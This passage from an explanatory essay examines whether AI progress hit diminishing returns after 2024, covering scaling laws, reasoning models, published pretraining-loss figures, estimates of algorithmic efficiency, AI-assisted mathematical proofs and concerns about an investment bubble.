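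Sceptics reply that nobody can schedule such improvements. Companies could simply buy more data and computing power, and much of the optimism about scale came from how predictable the results were. If further progress depends on new ideas, the old curves no longer justify that confidence. That's fair, but the disagreement is then about how hard the new ideas are to find, and the paper has no evidence on that. People who accept every number in the paper can also disagree about what counts as a breakthrough. Those who think repeated attempts and self-checking are ordinary engineering will expect progress to continue, while those who think AI needs an entirely new way of learning will not.

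### Whether the result was already known

The scaling laws of 2020 and 2022 already implied diminishing returns. *Scaling ‘Diminishing Returns’*, a very short note on the writer Gwern's website, proposes using the term only when models do worse than the known scaling laws predict. The paper doesn't compare models with those predictions, so by Gwern's standard it contains no evidence of a slowdown.

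The two kinds of curve can also look very similar. Suppose that each doubling of some input cuts a model's error by 5%, as Kaplan and colleagues found for parameters. Ten times the input then leaves 84% of the original error, a hundred times leaves 71% and a thousand times leaves 60%. The steps shrink only slowly (16, 13 and 11 points), so error plotted against the logarithm of the input would be nearly a straight line over this range. Someone who knew the scaling laws might well see nothing new in the paper's plots.

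But the horizontal axis in the usual scaling laws is total data, while in the paper it is the number of examples of a single concept. Two datasets of the same size can contain very different numbers of wormsnake examples, and a formula based only on total size gives the same result for both.

The concept-by-concept version also implies that more data of the same kind would never let a rare concept catch up with a common one, at least until the common one got close to 100%. An average across concepts hides this. If one concept has a million examples and another has 100, the invented slope of 10 points puts them 40 points apart. Doubling the whole dataset adds 3 points to each, so the gap is still 40. In the paper's own tests, the gap between ordinary and rare concepts did shrink in larger and better models, so the simple formula is too pessimistic here, and the shrinkage must come from something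 other than the number of examples.

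## What happened to AI progress after the video, 2024 to 2026

Six months after the video, the idea that progress was levelling off gained support inside the industry. In November 2024 Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had helped popularise scaling, told Reuters that the results of larger pretraining had plateaued. He said the 2010s had been "the age of scaling" and everyone was now looking for the next thing. The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, Orion, improved on GPT-4 much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, and that it might not write code any better than earlier models. Its sources said that companies were running out of good training text, and that adding text written by older models made a new model too similar to the old ones. Bloomberg reported a similar slowdown.

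These reports addressed the question in the video's title more directly than the paper had, because they compared new LLMs with old ones. But they relied heavily on unnamed employees. Sutskever also stood to benefit if money no longer determined which company led, since his new company had far less of it than its rivals. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, by which time the company's best results were coming from a different kind of model.

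### Reasoning models

OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. A reasoning model is an LLM that has learned in post-training to work through a problem in many intermediate steps before it answers. Developers usually teach this with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as maths questions with a known answer or code that must pass a test. The model attempts each problem several times, and the program marks the attempts. Training then makes the steps in the successful attempts more probable and those in the failed attempts less probable. Nobody has to write worked solutions, so the method doesn't depend on finding more text on the web.

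The model also uses more computation on each answer. A model that writes thousands of words of reasoning before answering has more chances to detect a mistake or try another approach than one that answers immediately.

Pound turned to this kind of model in Computerphile's *DeepSeek is a Game Changer for AI*, published on 28 January 2025. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had just released a reasoning model, R1, for anyone to download. According to the video's description, the model needed far less hardware and investment. The description also links to DeepSeek's papers on R1 and on V3, the LLM from which it trained R1. The video's title is much more enthusiastic than the one from May 2024, but the two don't conflict, because a cheaper way to reach a given level of performance can still have diminishing returns.

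Later figures make it possible to separate the effects of pretraining and post-training. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and the first author of the 2020 scaling law paper, published the company's pretraining results and compared them with OpenAI's. The table gives some of the numbers, as reported by the Chinese technology publication 机器之心 in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Pretraining loss is a model's average error in predicting text before any post-training, so lower is better. AECI is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score.

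| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

(The two companies measure loss on different text, so an OpenAI loss can't be compared with an Anthropic one.)

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost the same pretraining loss, yet o3 scored 22 points more than GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 (Orion) had clearly better pretraining than any of them but scored only 10 points more than GPT-4o. So the reports were right that Orion was a modest improvement compared with what post-training could do.

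According to a recent entry in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a thread of short posts on LessWrong, the best score on the capability index began rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when reasoning models arrived. The newspapers were therefore reporting a slowdown at about the time progress sped up by this measure. The change came almost entirely from OpenAI's models. Progress in Anthropic's models sped up by a similar amount about a year later.

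It is unclear how much reasoning training helps with rare concepts. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, describes pretraining as the stage that gives a model its knowledge, and post-training as the stage that lets the model access it. If that is roughly right, practice on maths problems won't teach a model what a wormsnake looks like. Reasoning models improved through a method that the paper discussed in the video didn't cover, so their progress leaves its finding about concept frequency largely intact.

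### GPT-5 and the return of the plateau

The debate resumed in August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5 and many people found it disappointing. Two weeks later, the computer scientist Cal Newport asked in *What if AI Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?* whether current AI was about as good as it would get for a while. He wrote that GPT-5 was slightly better than earlier models at some things and worse at others. More than 4,000 people signed a petition to bring back GPT-4o.

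Newport argued that GPT-3 and GPT-4 had improved so much because OpenAI made them larger and pretrained them on more text, and that this stopped working as well some time after GPT-4. Companies then turned to post-training, which in his view refines a model for particular tasks without making it broadly more capable. He compared pretraining to building a car and post-training to souping it up. Gary Marcus gave this view some support, telling Newport that he didn't hear many companies describe the 2025 models as much more useful than those of 2024, despite their better benchmark scores.

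That last point was fair, since a company can train for a benchmark without making its product more useful. But the car comparison works only if tuning can improve models just a little, and Newport gave little reason to believe this beyond the recent disappointment. One reader objected to the title, writing that LLMs might stop improving but that "AI" is a much broader term, and that human brains show far more is possible.

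Pound seems to have reached a similar view. According to a machine-generated summary on daily.dev, he argued in a 53-minute interview, online by January 2026, that AI is a bubble but still transformative, and that scaling has plateaued. He also argued that traditional machine learning suits many tasks better than LLMs do, and that programmers still need to learn the fundamentals.

"Scaling has plateaued" is a stronger claim than anything viewers reported from the 2024 video, although the phrase comes from the summary and may not be Pound's. It could mean that larger pretraining runs no longer brought worthwhile gains, which many researchers believed at the time. It could also mean that AI overall had stopped improving, which would have been hard to defend even then, given how much reasoning models had improved since 2024.

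### Pretraining picks up again

*Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026 by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives the pretraining loss for the company's models since GPT-3.5. Pachocki proposed that AI developers use this number to agree on safety limits, but it is also the best public evidence on whether gains from pretraining had stalled.

Raschka explains how to compute a model's loss on a text it hasn't trained on. The loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probabilities that the model gave in advance to each token in the text. GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 means that it typically gave the correct token a probability of about 40%. GPT-6.2 Astra's loss of 0.761 corresponds to about 47%.

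The loss fell unevenly. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the AI evaluation organisation METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi (2026) notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little, despite being almost three years apart, and that the improvement resumed with GPT-5.3.

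Sutskever and Newport had therefore described OpenAI's pretraining in 2024 and 2025 rather well. But they, or the people who based forecasts on what they said, mistook a pause for a limit. Bigger pretraining runs still lowered the loss. GPT-4.5's loss was well below GPT-4o's, at a time when pretraining had supposedly stopped working. But GPT-4.5 was probably expensive to run, and reasoning training offered more improvement for the money.

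The seven-fold figure may be misleading. OpenAI used a small sample of text from its own codebase, and Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI scaling, suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. thezvi doubts this but accepts it is possible. A developer can also lower the loss on code by adding more code to the training mix, which wouldn't make a model better at recognising birds. 机器之心 reports from METR's analysis that the capability index hasn't sped up nearly as much.

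Anthropic's results make it less likely that the recovery is purely an artefact. Loss was level at 0.279 for the three Sonnet models released between June 2024 and February 2025, but had fallen to 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model as of early December 2026. This recovery is milder than OpenAI's, but it involves a different company's models and was measured on different text.

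### Exponential costs and exponential efficiency

None of this refutes diminishing returns. *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), an essay by Ord published by Forethought, gives the most forceful account of them. It begins with a chart that OpenAI published with o1, which shows accuracy on a mathematics competition rising in a nearly straight line as computing power increases, both in training and in answering. The horizontal axis is logarithmic, so reasoning models follow much the same kind of curve as the CLIP models in the 2024 paper.

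Ord then reworks the 2020 scaling law for LLMs. It has the form

loss = k × compute^(−0.05)

Doubling the computing power cuts the loss by only about 3%. Halving the loss takes 20 doublings, or about a million times as much computing power. Ord points out that computer scientists would normally regard a method whose computing needs grow this fast as close to brute force. OpenAI used about 70 times as much computing power for GPT-3 as for GPT-2, and about 70 times as much for GPT-4 as for GPT-3, with one noticeable improvement each time.

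Ord used estimates by the research group Epoch AI that the computing power used for training grew fourfold a year, and that better algorithms cut the amount needed for a given result to a third each year. He objects that better algorithms only lower the starting amount. If the next step needs ten times as much computing power as the last one, it still does after a year of algorithmic progress, even though both need less than before.

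This is right about cost, but a forecast of progress over time must also account for how quickly the starting price falls. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, twice Ord's figure. The base-10 logarithm of 6 is 0.78, so a sixfold gain is 0.78 of a tenfold step. The table shows this calculation for an invented benchmark where every tenfold increase in effective computing power adds 10 points.

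| What grows | Factor per year | Tenfold steps per year | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms, Ord's figure | 3 | 0.48 | 4.8 |
| Computing power, Ord's figure | 4 | 0.60 | 6.0 |
| Algorithms, Ho and colleagues' figure | 6 | 0.78 | 7.8 |
| Computing power (4) and algorithms (6) | 24 | 1.38 | 13.8 |

With the sixfold figure, the score would rise by nearly 8 points a year even without any more chips. Ord would probably accept this arithmetic. He writes that progress has been impressive over time but poor per unit of resources, and he allows that a better learning method may change this. The main uncertainty is whether the efficiency gains will last.

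So far they seem to have held up. According to 机器之心's account, Kaplan (2026) argues in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has accounted for most of the recent gains in capability. He reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that were the best available at the time. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25, by Ord's figures. If Anthropic's training runs had followed the trend of growing fourfold each year from GPT-4's release in March 2023, they would have used well over 10^27 operations by late 2026. Kaplan has an interest in presenting Anthropic's researchers as the source of its success, but his figure for computing power is a specific factual statement, and it is hard to reconcile with the view that better models require ever larger training runs. He adds that computing power is still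 perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all use a lot of it.

The yearly factor is uncertain, however. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with the public methods and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. They found that better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, and better model recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. Together, these gains made training about 44 times as efficient in six years, or a little under twice as efficient each year, which is far below both estimates in the table.

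Part of the gap may come from the size of their experiments. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many innovations help little in small training runs and much more in large ones. In his hypothetical example, a technique improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 at 10^20 operations and by a factor of 4 at 10^25. This also weakens Ord's objection somewhat, because an algorithm that helps more as runs get larger reduces the computing power needed both at the start and for each further step. The effect is small in Davidson's example, where five tenfold increases in computing power with the technique are equivalent to about 5.6 without it.

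Using computing power more efficiently doesn't supply more examples of a rare concept. If a dataset has 50 pictures of a wormsnake, a faster algorithm still has only those 50 to learn from, although a better model may learn more from each. Patel and Han's result complicates this a little, because some of what they count as better data comes from broader collection from the web, which could turn up more wormsnakes. But they tested their models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple choice, so their average score is weak evidence about performance on rare concepts. The capability index could rise steadily while a model continues to confuse two similar snakes.

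### Two mathematical results

The late 2026 results in mathematics are hard to reconcile with a peak in 2024. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. This conjecture limits how far the number of primes up to a given point can stray from a standard estimate. Mathematicians had failed to prove it since 1859, and Yates (2026) notes in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* that it carried a million-dollar prize.

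Alpöge released the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every step of a mathematical argument. The proof was 17 million lines long. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, points out that this is probably more Lean code than people had ever written. Independent mathematicians ran the proof through several proof checkers, and two organisations responsible for Lean and its mathematical library endorsed it the next day.

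The other result concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. OpenAI had released a solution to the famous open problem about these equations in September. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger solution on the same day as the Riemann announcement.

These results bear on the broader reading of the 2024 paper, that a model can do well only at what it has seen many times. Claude couldn't have recalled a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because its training data contained none, but it could draw on a great deal of related mathematics. It also had help. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes how Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

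Mathematics also suits this kind of training unusually well. A computer can check a proof, so a model can practise on an almost unlimited supply of problems. A program can check a plant diagnosis only if somebody already knows what is wrong with the plant. Success in mathematics is therefore strong evidence against a general peak, but weak evidence about the obscure species that Udandarao and colleagues tested.

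### The bubble

Pound can consistently describe AI as both a bubble and transformative, because a bubble is a matter of prices. Investors create one if they pay more for companies and data centres than the eventual profits will justify. They can overpay or pay sensible prices whether or not the technology is still improving. According to the summary of his interview, Pound predicts that the hype will die down as costs outpace revenue. That business claim and his technical claim about scaling could each be true without the other.

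By late 2025, the IMF, the Bank of England and several large banks were among those warning that valuations had reached levels last seen around the dotcom crash, according to *AI's double bubble trouble*, a Financial Times column (Thornhill, 2025). Technology executives replied that an industrial bubble, which leaves useful things behind, is better than a purely financial one. Thornhill thought both were probably happening at once.

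A crash could still slow the technology itself. Companies pay for their experiments and reinforcement learning largely with investors' money. If investors cut back, computing power would grow more slowly, and researchers would have less of it to find further efficiency gains.
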